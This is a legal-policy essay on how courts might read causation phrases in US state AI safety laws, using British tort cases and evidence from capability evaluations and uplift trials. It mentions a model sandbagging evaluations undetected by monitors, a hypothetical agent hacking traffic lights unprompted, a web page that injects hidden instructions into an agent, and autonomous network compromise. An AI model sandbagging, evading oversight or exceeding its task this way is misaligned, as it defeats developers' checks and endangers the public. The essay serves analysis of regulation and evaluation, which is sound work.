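British courts have used almost the same words for seventy years. Their cases show how something can contribute to a harm even if nobody can prove that the harm would not have happened without it.

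John Wardlaw worked for eight years in a Scottish steel foundry and developed a lung disease from breathing silica dust. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and the employer was not at fault for that because nobody then knew how to prevent it. The rest came from grinders whose dust extractors the employer had failed to keep clear. The evidence could not show whether Wardlaw would have stayed healthy if he had breathed only the hammer dust. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), the House of Lords still found for him, because he had to prove only that the grinder dust had materially contributed to his disease. Lord Reid treated any contribution as material unless it was too small to count in law.

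The grinder dust was certainly part of what had made Wardlaw ill. Under this rule, he did not have to prove that he would have stayed well without it.

An attack could produce similar evidence. Suppose the nerve-agent group got past twenty difficult steps, fifteen with textbooks and five with the model, and chat records show that it followed the model's advice on those five. Nobody can say whether it would have managed them without the model, so the state cannot prove but-for causation. It can still prove that the group used the model's help to make the weapon, much as Wardlaw could prove that he had inhaled dust from the grinders.

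*Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008) extended the idea beyond dust cases. A patient who was too weak to clear her own vomit choked and suffered brain damage. Both poor hospital care and an illness that was nobody's fault had weakened her, and doctors could not say whether the illness alone would have left her too weak. The Court of Appeal held the ministry liable because the poor care had made a more than negligible contribution to her weakness. In *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), the Privy Council said that *Bailey* had not departed from the but-for test, so British judges disagree about how far the rule goes.

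*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988) also shows a limit to the rule. A hospital gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and he lost most of his sight. Excess oxygen can cause that kind of blindness, but so can several other conditions he had. The House of Lords decided that proving the oxygen was a possible cause was not enough, because it might have played no part. The same problem would arise if a group got the same missing step from an AI model and from an online forum, then destroyed its notes. If nobody could tell which answer the group used, the state could prove that the model offered help but not that the help contributed to the attack.

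Courts have occasionally accepted weaker proof of causation. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), a worker who cleaned brick kilns developed dermatitis after cycling home covered in dust because his employer provided no showers. Doctors could say that showers would have reduced the risk, but not that they would have prevented the disease. He won because the employer had materially increased the risk. Judges have since limited that approach to a few kinds of cases, mainly those in which science cannot identify the source of a disease. They would have little reason to extend it to a case in which the evidence is missing only because a group destroyed its notes.

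None of these British decisions binds an American court, which would start from its own state's law. California courts use the substantial-factor test, which *Rutherford* applied to asbestos in a way similar to the British cases. Illinois courts commonly ask whether conduct was "a material element and a substantial factor" in an injury, so the word "material" would be familiar to them. The British cases are most useful as evidence of what "materially contribute" can mean to lawyers, including those who draft bills.

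### Compared with "caused or materially enabled"

In ordinary English, "contribute" is a weaker word than "enable". Enabling an attack suggests making it possible, but a person can contribute to an attack that would have happened anyway. For example, a donor who gives $1,000 to a campaign that already has enough money has still contributed to it.

The rest of the definition supports this wider reading. The laws exclude information that is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. If "materially contribute" already required a but-for cause, this exclusion would have little effect, because attackers who could easily have found the information elsewhere would usually have succeeded without the model. The requirement that the other source not be a foundation model would have even less effect. If the only other source were a rival's chatbot, the developer could not use the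 exclusion, but it could still cite that chatbot to show that its own model had made no difference.

This argument is good but not conclusive. The combined-software exclusion repeats the material-contribution requirement, so the drafters evidently tolerated some repetition. A judge might also read "materially contribute" as a plain-language version of California's substantial-factor test, which usually includes a but-for test.

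New York's legislative history supports the same reading as the exclusion, though weakly. Legislators replaced a text that required a "substantial factor" with one that does not, and Gluck describes the result as a broad standard. Courts often presume that a change in wording is meant to change the meaning. But New York was adopting California's whole definition, so its legislators may only have wanted the two states' laws to match.

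The readings lead to different results if a chemist had already agreed to give the group the missing step, but the model supplied it a day earlier. Under SB 1047, the developer would probably have won, because the attack would have happened anyway. Under the enacted laws, the state could argue that the model contributed because the group used its answer. *Bonnington* only partly supports this argument, because Wardlaw won when nobody knew what would have happened without the grinder dust, whereas here the chemist is known to have been ready to help.

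A court also has less reason to insist on a strict test under these laws than in an ordinary lawsuit. Wardlaw's employer had to pay for the whole disease even though most of the dust was not its fault. Under SB 53, a finding of material contribution affects what the developer has to assess, publish and report, but it doesn't make the developer owe the victims anything.

### What the phrase now controls

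A large developer has to apply the phrase "materially contribute" when it writes its frontier AI framework, which must describe thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer must identify capabilities that could create a material risk of a material contribution to an attack, but it does not have to predict the attack itself. It must then describe how it tests for these capabilities and what it does when it finds them. According to the California committee's September analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for this. New York requires slightly more, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" these matters, while California and Illinois require it to describe how the developer "approaches" them.

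Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, a developer releasing a model that would pose a catastrophic risk would have had to explain why it decided to go ahead. The enacted laws have no such requirement, so in the risk assessment summaries now published with new models, a company can report whether a model passed the company's own thresholds without stating whether it poses a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

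The meaning of "materially contribute" also affects whether a company's statements about risk are false. Suppose a company believes that only a but-for cause counts as a material contribution, and therefore announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk. If a court later chooses a wider reading, the announcement may be false. The company would still have a defense, because all three laws protect statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and several readings are reasonable until a court settles the meaning.

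After an attack, the definition helps determine whether the company has to report it. One kind of critical safety incident is harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a risk is catastrophic only if it was foreseeable and material. A company that had honestly estimated the chance of the railway attack at one in a hundred million could argue that the risk was not material, so it did not have to report the attack. A judge would probably answer that the attack is itself strong evidence that the estimate was wrong. Still, companies with the best-protected models would have the strongest argument for not reporting, which is odd in a law meant to inform the state about unexpected failures.

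Other kinds of incident have simpler causal links and much lower thresholds. A developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that "results in" death or bodily injury, and a loss of control "causing" either. One injured person is enough in both cases. Even if nobody is hurt, the developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

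### From the legal phrase to capability thresholds

Developers can't easily test whether a model would "materially contribute" to catastrophic harm, so they use capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes these thresholds as points at which particular capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Most of the policies were voluntary at first, and companies have since had to adapt them to the statutes.

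Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may differ from what the law requires. The new framework covers cyber offense, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it uses a tiered system to evaluate models in each area. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes its earlier Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the earlier document "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

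The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The railway attack, with sixty victims, would fall far below that threshold but still meet the legal definition.

That version also set its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables novices to create known threats. This is a test of counterfactual uplift against a fixed baseline, the kind California dropped from SB 1047. SB 53, unlike this test, doesn't specify who receives the help or what they could have used instead.

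Anthropic's recent thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also concern how much a model helps. *CB Threat Models*, which summarizes them, says a model reaches the CB-2 level if it can "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to obtain and use weapons that could do damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". These thresholds appear to belong to the voluntary policy, not the statutory framework. CB-2 alone would miss almost every attack near the legal minimum of more than 50 victims, so a company also needs a lower tier, such as Anthropic's CB-1. Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk in that tier "very low but not negligible", according to the same summary. Lord Reid would have called a contribution of that size material, but whether a *risk* of that size is material under SB 53 is still an open question.

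The first public accusation under SB 53 was that a developer had broken its own framework, which is a violation even if nobody is hurt. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had classified as high-risk for cybersecurity, without following its own safety commitments. A court testing this allegation would have to interpret OpenAI's wording about safeguards, but might never need to decide what "materially contribute" means.

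The attorney general can enforce a strict threshold that a company puts in its statutory framework. If the company puts the same threshold only in a voluntary policy, the state would first have to show that the policy is part of the statutory framework, or that the company misled the public about following the policy.

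## The same phrase used to limit liability: Illinois SB 3444

Illinois SB 3444, which never came to a vote, used the phrase "caused or materially enabled" to set the scope of a liability shield. A broad reading would have protected developers whose models contributed to a catastrophe, since the shield could have freed them from paying the victims. Under the enacted laws, a broad reading instead gives those developers more to report.

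### What the developer had to do

The text from the Illinois General Assembly set two conditions for the shield. The developer must not have caused the critical harms "intentionally or recklessly", and it must have published a safety and security protocol, followed that protocol before release, and published a transparency report at release. The shield was not limited to any type of lawsuit, so it would apparently have covered claims of careless design and of strict liability for a defective product.

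The conditions for this protection were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of topics such as testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, and the developer could redact parts of it. For each threshold, the developer had to give examples of what it "may" do once a model reached it, so a protocol that allowed release in every case would have qualified. The developer had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release". If it promised to monitor accounts but stopped reading the alerts after release, it would have kept its protection unless a court found it reckless.

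A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. It would then "be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains both the publication requirements and the condition about intent and recklessness. Read literally, this provision might have protected even a reckless developer. A court would probably have applied it only to the publication requirements, because "complied" doesn't naturally describe not having been reckless.

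### A lawsuit with the arguments reversed

Suppose the nerve-agent attack on the railway station killed or seriously injured 120 people. The company had flagged the group's account weeks earlier and told nobody. The families sue for negligence, arguing that the company should have called the police, and the company relies on SB 3444.

The company now has to show that the attack was a critical harm, so its lawyers try to prove how useful the model was. They produce the chat records and call a chemist, who testifies that the group could never have completed the missing step alone. The families' lawyers reply that the step was in a textbook, that a friend of the group had offered to help, and that the model saved two days at most. Developers would normally make those arguments, but the families can make them without weakening their own case, which depends on the company's failure to warn the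 police. If a court accepts that the company had a duty to warn, the families can argue that a warning might have let the police stop the attack, whether or not the model had helped with it.

The families would be in a much worse position if they sued over the release of the model itself, because they would have to prove that the careless release caused the deaths. If they proved that the attack would not have happened without the model, they would also have proved that the model "materially enabled" it, on any reading of the phrase, and that would protect the company from liability. They could not avoid this by denying that the model had made a difference, because then they would have no case.

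The shield has one gap, which appears when two companies' models each supply the whole missing step. A court using the substantial-factor test could hold either company negligent, but on a strict but-for reading of "materially enabled", the attack would not be a critical harm and neither company would have the shield. The but-for reading would therefore have helped victims under SB 3444, although it was the reading that would have helped developers most under SB 1047.

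Courts often narrowly interpret laws that take away a right to sue, so Illinois courts might well have given "caused or materially enabled" a narrow reading. California's SB 1047, by contrast, required courts to construe the bill liberally, so the phrase could have ended up with a broader meaning there.

Other parts of the definition also have the opposite effect when it is used to limit liability. SB 3444 had no exclusion for public information, an omission that would make a safety duty stricter but here would have broadened the company's protection from liability. The company would also have had a reason to argue for a higher casualty count. If 97 people had died or suffered plainly serious injuries, its lawyers would have argued that three other people's broken wrists were serious injuries too, in order to reach the threshold of 100.

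The definition required only that "a frontier model" caused or materially enabled the harm, and did not specify whose. Suppose a developer's small chemistry model gave a group most of the help it used in an attack, but a frontier model helped with one other step. The developer could argue that the whole attack was a critical harm and that the shield covered its small model too. The publication requirements referred to "the frontier model", which suggests the drafters were thinking only of harm from the developer's own frontier model, but the shield's wording did not include that limit.

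To win with this defense, the company would have had to say in open court that its model helped make a mass killing possible. If it had not reported the attack under California's SB 53, it would have had trouble explaining why.

### Would reckless enabling keep the protection?

SB 3444 protected developers from liability for harms that a model caused *or materially enabled*, unless the developer intentionally or recklessly *caused* them.

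Suppose a company's tests show that its model can reliably guide amateurs through the hardest steps in making a nerve agent. Its managers read the results but release the model without filters because a competitor is about to launch. The company's published protocol allows this. A group then uses the model to attack the station. The bill did not define "recklessly", but in Illinois law the word usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as these managers did. It is less clear whether they recklessly caused the deaths or only recklessly enabled them.

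The company would argue that the bill uses both "caused" and "enabled", so "enabled" must cover something that "caused" does not, and that the drafters left enabling out of the exception. On this view, the attackers caused the deaths and the company keeps its protection from liability. The exception would then hardly ever apply to weapons, since people carry out nearly all such attacks. Even a company that sold unfiltered access to customers it knew were planning a massacre could claim that it had only enabled the killings.

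The families would reply that "cause" has its ordinary negligence-law meaning, under which a person can cause harm through someone else's foreseeable crime. They could add that the difference in wording may not mean much, because the definition concerns what the *model* did and the exception concerns what the *developer* did. The bill's official synopsis gives them some support. It describes the covered harms simply as "critical harms caused by the frontier model", which suggests that its writer took "caused" to include enabling.

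| What the developer did | If "cause" excludes enabling | If "cause" includes enabling |
|---|---|---|
| Ran good tests that missed the danger | Protected | Protected |
| Ran careless tests that missed the danger | Protected | Protected |
| Knew the model would help attackers and released it anyway | Protected | Probably not protected |
| Knew its agent committed crimes unprompted and released it anyway | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

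The families have the better argument, because the company's reading gives the exception almost no effect in one of the bill's two pathways. But they would still have to show that the attackers' crime did not break the chain of causation, as the World Trade Center bombing did for the fertilizer makers. The bill also required the recklessness to relate to "the critical harms", so a company that knowingly risked a few poisonings but never considered a massacre could argue that it had not been reckless about the massacre.

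The drafters could have settled the issue by adding "or materially enable" to the exception. That would not have changed the result for careless testing, probably the most likely accusation in a real lawsuit, because the bill excused it on either reading.

### OpenAI's support and the critics' case

OpenAI endorsed the bill, which Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, describes as "an initiative of OpenAI". The company argued publicly that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

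Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's scope, since developers would have remained liable for harm to fewer than 100 people unless the property damage reached $1 billion. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when the law assigns liability for highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, also objected, saying that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

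By May, OpenAI had changed its position. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the bill's "liability safe harbor". She said OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

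That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. Under SB 3444, developers had to publish a protocol and a report only if they wanted the liability shield, and they faced no penalty for publishing nothing. Without the shield, the bill would have given developers almost no reason to do anything.

SB 315 required developers to publish safety frameworks without offering them a liability shield in return. This weakened one possible defense of SB 3444, that its shield was a fair exchange for more transparency, especially as a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt a developer before it had compensated everyone. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315. In July, its chief global affairs officer listed safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the core of state legislation, without mentioning limits on liability (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and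 federal action*).

SB 3444 reached a hearing on 9 April. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026) lists it among 47 bills to be discussed but not voted on. According to the General Assembly's record, the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times before returning it to the Assignments committee on 22 May, the last recorded action.

### Rhode Island's opposite proposal

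A year earlier, in January 2025, Representative Lauren Carson introduced H5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), to make developers pay for some injuries even if they had been careful. Weil, who had argued for strict liability in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), supported the bill.

The bill borrowed SB 1047's definitions of covered models and derivatives, but it had no minimum number of victims. To win, an injured person would have had to show that:

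- they were not a user of the model and had suffered a kind of harm that negligence law recognizes;
- the model's conduct "factually and proximately caused" the injury;
- the same conduct by an adult human of sound mind would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime;
- neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

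Suppose a delivery company tells an AI agent to get its vans across town faster. Without being asked, the agent breaks into the city's traffic-light system and turns every light on the route green. A van hits the car of a driver who also had a green light. If she sues, she has to prove factual causation, meaning that the collision would not have happened if the agent had left the lights alone. She also has to prove proximate causation, and probably can, because collisions are an obvious result of tampering with traffic lights.

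Under H5224, she would not have had to prove that the developer was careless. In an ordinary negligence case, she would have to identify something the developer should have done differently, such as another round of safety training, and show that it would have stopped the agent. That is difficult, since even the developer may not know how the agent would have behaved after different training. H5224 would instead have had her compare what the agent did to the lights with what would have happened if it had done nothing, which is much easier.

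If the agent's interference had seriously injured 120 drivers, SB 3444 would have protected a qualifying developer that was merely careless, while H5224 would have made the developer liable even if it had been careful. The bills differ less on the railway attack, where H5224 would have given victims no new claim because the group using the model intended the harm. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) presents the Rhode Island bill as a remedy for accidents, which often leave victims with no claim against the user and little chance of proving the developer negligent.

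One defense H5224 gave developers was to prove that the model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. But a developer could not argue that a model has no mental states. If a tort required intent, the court would presume that the model had it if a human acting the same way would have, though the developer could rebut that presumption.

The trade group TechNet objected that developers would be liable for models that other people had built on theirs, "regardless of the acts of intervening third parties". *HB 5224* (Gilrein, 2025), TechNet's submission to the House Judiciary Committee, predicted that nobody would be able to release large open models. TechNet overlooked the condition that protected developers when a user or modifier intended the conduct or could have anticipated it, but it was right that the bill did not define "user". If a stranger hid instructions on a web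 page and tricked the delivery company's agent into changing the lights, the stranger might be neither a user nor a modifier, and the developer could be strictly liable for the stranger's crime.

The committee held the bill for further study on 11 February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025), and the Senate version was also held for further study in March. Carson introduced a successor, H 8052, in February 2026. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) still requires factual and proximate causation but extends strict liability to AI systems of any size and to injured users.

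H 8052 also makes the defense based on human standards of care an "absolute defense" that also covers claims under existing law. Suppose a developer tested its agent badly, but the agent drove a van as carefully as a competent human would have and still hit someone. Under H5224, the victim could still have sued for ordinary negligence over the testing. H 8052 would let the developer defeat that claim too, narrowing liability in this case even though the bill is meant to widen it.

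## What evidence would meet each wording

Each of these wordings depends on facts about what a model can do for an attacker. The developer has to determine these facts before release. After an attack, the attorney general or, under SB 3444, a company that wants to keep its liability shield may have to prove them. Four kinds of test supply most of the evidence, each for a different causal question.

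| Test | What it compares | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | The model's answers and those of human experts | Is the model's help at an expert's level? |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' attempts to get dangerous help, with safeguards on or off | Would the model give such help to somebody who tried hard? |
| Randomised uplift trial | People with the model and people without it | How much does the model raise a person's chance of success? |
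| Unaided test | Nothing; the model gets a goal and works alone | Could the model do the damage without a skilled person? |

Only the trial directly compares people who have the model with people who don't, so it is the best evidence for wording that requires a but-for cause or counterfactual uplift. But it is slow and expensive, so a developer about to release a model will often have to rely on the other three.

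### Knowledge tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, gives the model's scores on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI compared each score with a threshold based on human experts.

| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
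| Published laboratory methods | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished laboratory methods | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

On three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score that one expert in five would beat. On the test of tacit knowledge (know-how that people learn at the bench and rarely write down), the threshold is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. The expert groups had only 36 people for virology, 19 for the published methods and 12 for the unpublished ones.

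GPT-6 Astra refuses some dangerous questions, so its ordinary score can understate what it knows. Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives an upper limit. On the tacit-knowledge test, this moves the model's score from well below the threshold to well above it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, left out refused questions when it ran its virology test on a pre-release version, and the model scored 58 percent. No single method suits every case, because refusals hinder an ordinary customer but not a group that has stolen the weights and trained the refusals away.

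Three of the four adjusted scores passed their thresholds, and OpenAI placed the model in its "High" category for biology and chemistry. The company called this a precaution because laboratory trials might later change the conclusion.

Results like these are good evidence of "expert-level assistance" under the enacted laws, at least if that phrase describes the answer and not its effect. They are weaker evidence that a model would "materially contribute" to an attack, because a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The tests may also concern a different weapon from the one used. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological attacks could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. After the railway attack, a developer with a similar policy might have hundreds of test answers about viruses and very few about nerve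 agents.

### Red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. They can test a model with its safeguards off to learn what it is able to do, which bears on SB 1047's duty to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of enabling a critical harm. Testing with the safeguards on shows how likely a user is to get help causing such a harm, which matters more for a ban that depended on what the model "will" do. The California Legislature told developers to choose a testing procedure that took safeguards into account "as appropriate", so both kinds of result would have been relevant.

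OpenAI also uses automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several messages. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. This measures the risk from a determined group better than an average refusal rate does, because the group needs to succeed only once.

Red-teamers usually judge how useful an answer looks without testing it. In one of SecureBio's exercises, a version of GPT-6 Astra without refusals gave the first response to earn full credit on both grading criteria. SecureBio's experts raised doubts about its efficiency and reliability, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

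In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) supports the original RAISE Act by citing OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. This finding is good evidence that misuse was foreseeable, but it does not show that any expert would succeed with the model and fail without it.

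### Trials with and without a model

In 2024, OpenAI and the research institute RAND published the best-known early trials. Both compared written work by people who had only the internet with work by people who also had a model, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Those models are long obsolete. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people without it. But the scores measure the quality of a plan, not its chance of success, so their ratio can't go directly into the formula for the probability of causation.

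*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Everyone had internet access and 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group anyone was in.

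The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 people without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

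Some other results favored the models:

- On growing and maintaining cells, 69 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.
- People with models finished that task about six days sooner.
- The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them.

After seeing the data, the researchers also pooled all the tasks. They estimated that a model raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By the arithmetic behind the doubling rule, a 1.4-fold rise means that about 30 percent of the successes with a model depended on it. At the top of the interval, the share is 62 percent. A state could not use this trial alone to show that a model was more likely than not a but-for cause of a novice's success, and a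 developer could not use it to show that models make no difference.

The results for smaller steps fit "materially contribute" better than a but-for test. A model that gets people through more of the work has contributed something, even if most of them never finish. But both groups of participants rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and a developer could cite that to argue that the information was already public.

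In a companion study to the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the central tasks. Both figures were far too high, and the predicted gap did not appear. A developer or regulator relying only on expert opinion should probably allow for errors of this size.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real group would have to do. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, so they may have missed some of the help it could give. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. When the study came out in February 2026, the models it tested were already being replaced, and no trial of this size has yet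 tested the models of late 2026.

### How large a trial has to be

Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed without a model and 10 percent with it. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and want at least an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. Those choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

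n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

Here p0 is 0.05 and p1 is 0.10. The first term is about 7.85, the sum in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the square of the difference is 0.0025. This gives about 432 people in each group, or 864 in total, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. About one in six of their participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. If a trial lost people at the same rate, it would need to recruit about 1,030 to end up with 864.

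The number of participants a trial needs grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 7.5 percent takes about 1,470 people in each group. If success is as rare as it would be in a real plot, a trial is not feasible, because detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would take about 23,500 people in each group. Researchers therefore use easier tasks, which more people can complete, but someone then has to argue that help with the easier task predicts help with the real one.

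A trial of 864 people would also show only that the model has some effect. A court applying the doubling rule strictly might want evidence that the model more than doubles the chance of success. Even if the model tripled that chance, from 5 to 15 percent, a trial would need about 1,180 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the model more than doubles it.

### A control group without AI

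Researchers in every trial also have to choose a baseline by deciding what the control group may use. Hong and colleagues blocked AI companies' sites and the AI summaries on search engines. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI tools to help them study, but excluding these four did not change the conclusions.

Blocking the control group's access to AI tools does not remove the web pages that AI has already written, and their share of the internet is growing. If some of the model's help reaches the control group through those pages, the trial will understate what the model adds to an internet without AI. This is hard to fix. Limiting the control group to an archive of the web from 2021 would exclude most AI writing, but also several years of ordinary science.

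An AI-free control group suits the enacted laws fairly well, because their exclusion for public information does not count any foundation model as a source. New York's A print, the May 2025 draft, would have required a control group with access to every rival's model, because its test removed only one developer's activities. A trial whose only control group is AI-free cannot show whether one company's model adds anything to the others.

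A control group that uses rivals' models soon goes out of date. According to the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, open-weight models lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 evaluations, and the gap was narrower in its more recent cyber tests. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their last session. By then, the best freely available model for a control group could be nearly as capable as the model being tested.

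### When the model carries out the attack

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps a person. They matter less if the person's only contribution is to type a goal.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a case. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate weak point. The institute gave each model the goal of taking control of the company's research systems but no further help.

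| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The AI Security Institute reported that the first model to finish one of its easier networks, in April, had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

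Twelve successes out of twelve imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent on that network. Such a small test can be this informative because the effect is so large and because the network would have been safe without an attack. If people with no hacking skill gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same goal and did nothing more, a trial comparing them with people who had no model would find success rates close to 100 percent and close to zero, respectively. That trial would measure the model's ability rather than the people's.

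The comparison with other models still matters because GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore added no successes, although it cut the median cost by about 60 percent. Under a company-by-company baseline, an equally capable model from a rival would add nothing either.

Under the enacted laws, the cyberattack pathway covers only attacks with no meaningful human oversight, so the most direct evidence is a test in which the model works without human help. Setting a goal and leaving the model to run overnight would hardly count as meaningful oversight, though no court has decided the point. A test of how well the model helps a skilled hacker would be much less useful. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the institute did not measure that kind of help.

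The test still falls well short of proving a catastrophic risk. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how a public version would behave. No security staff monitored the network or responded to the attack. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the goal was to gain control rather than do damage. Even a successful break-in at a real company would count only if the harm passed the laws' casualty or damage threshold.

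Some of these limits could make the models look weaker than they are. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test might also pass a harder one. A different evaluator, Irregular, did find a limit in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Against real software and hardware, the model succeeded on none of the hardest challenges and on 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

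Evaluation scores can also understate or overstate what a model can do. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing, although the tests pushed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also warned that the results of one cyber benchmark might be inflated, because the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different known flaw.

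Making a weapon differs from hacking because a person still has to do the physical work. For the nerve-agent group, a trial with people remains the best guide to what a model adds.

### The causal wording in company policies

Company policies word the causal link in nearly as many ways as the bills do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. Amplifying an existing pathway is close to contributing to a harm, while introducing a new one is closer to being a but-for cause, since nobody could have used that pathway before.

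For biology and chemistry, OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps novices beyond what the tools of 2021 could do. But the tests in its system card compare the model with experts, so the company has to use the model's knowledge to infer how much a novice would gain. Hong and colleagues found that this inference can be badly wrong. In cybersecurity, the test matches the threshold much better. A model is Critical if, given a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, and the AI Security Institute tested almost exactly that.

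These thresholds describe what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* adds a separate judgment about the likelihood of severe harm once safeguards are in place, which is closer to the statutory question of what the developer's activities *will* do. OpenAI also sometimes treats uncertainty about a model's capabilities as a reason for caution. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability, and only later concluded that the model had one.

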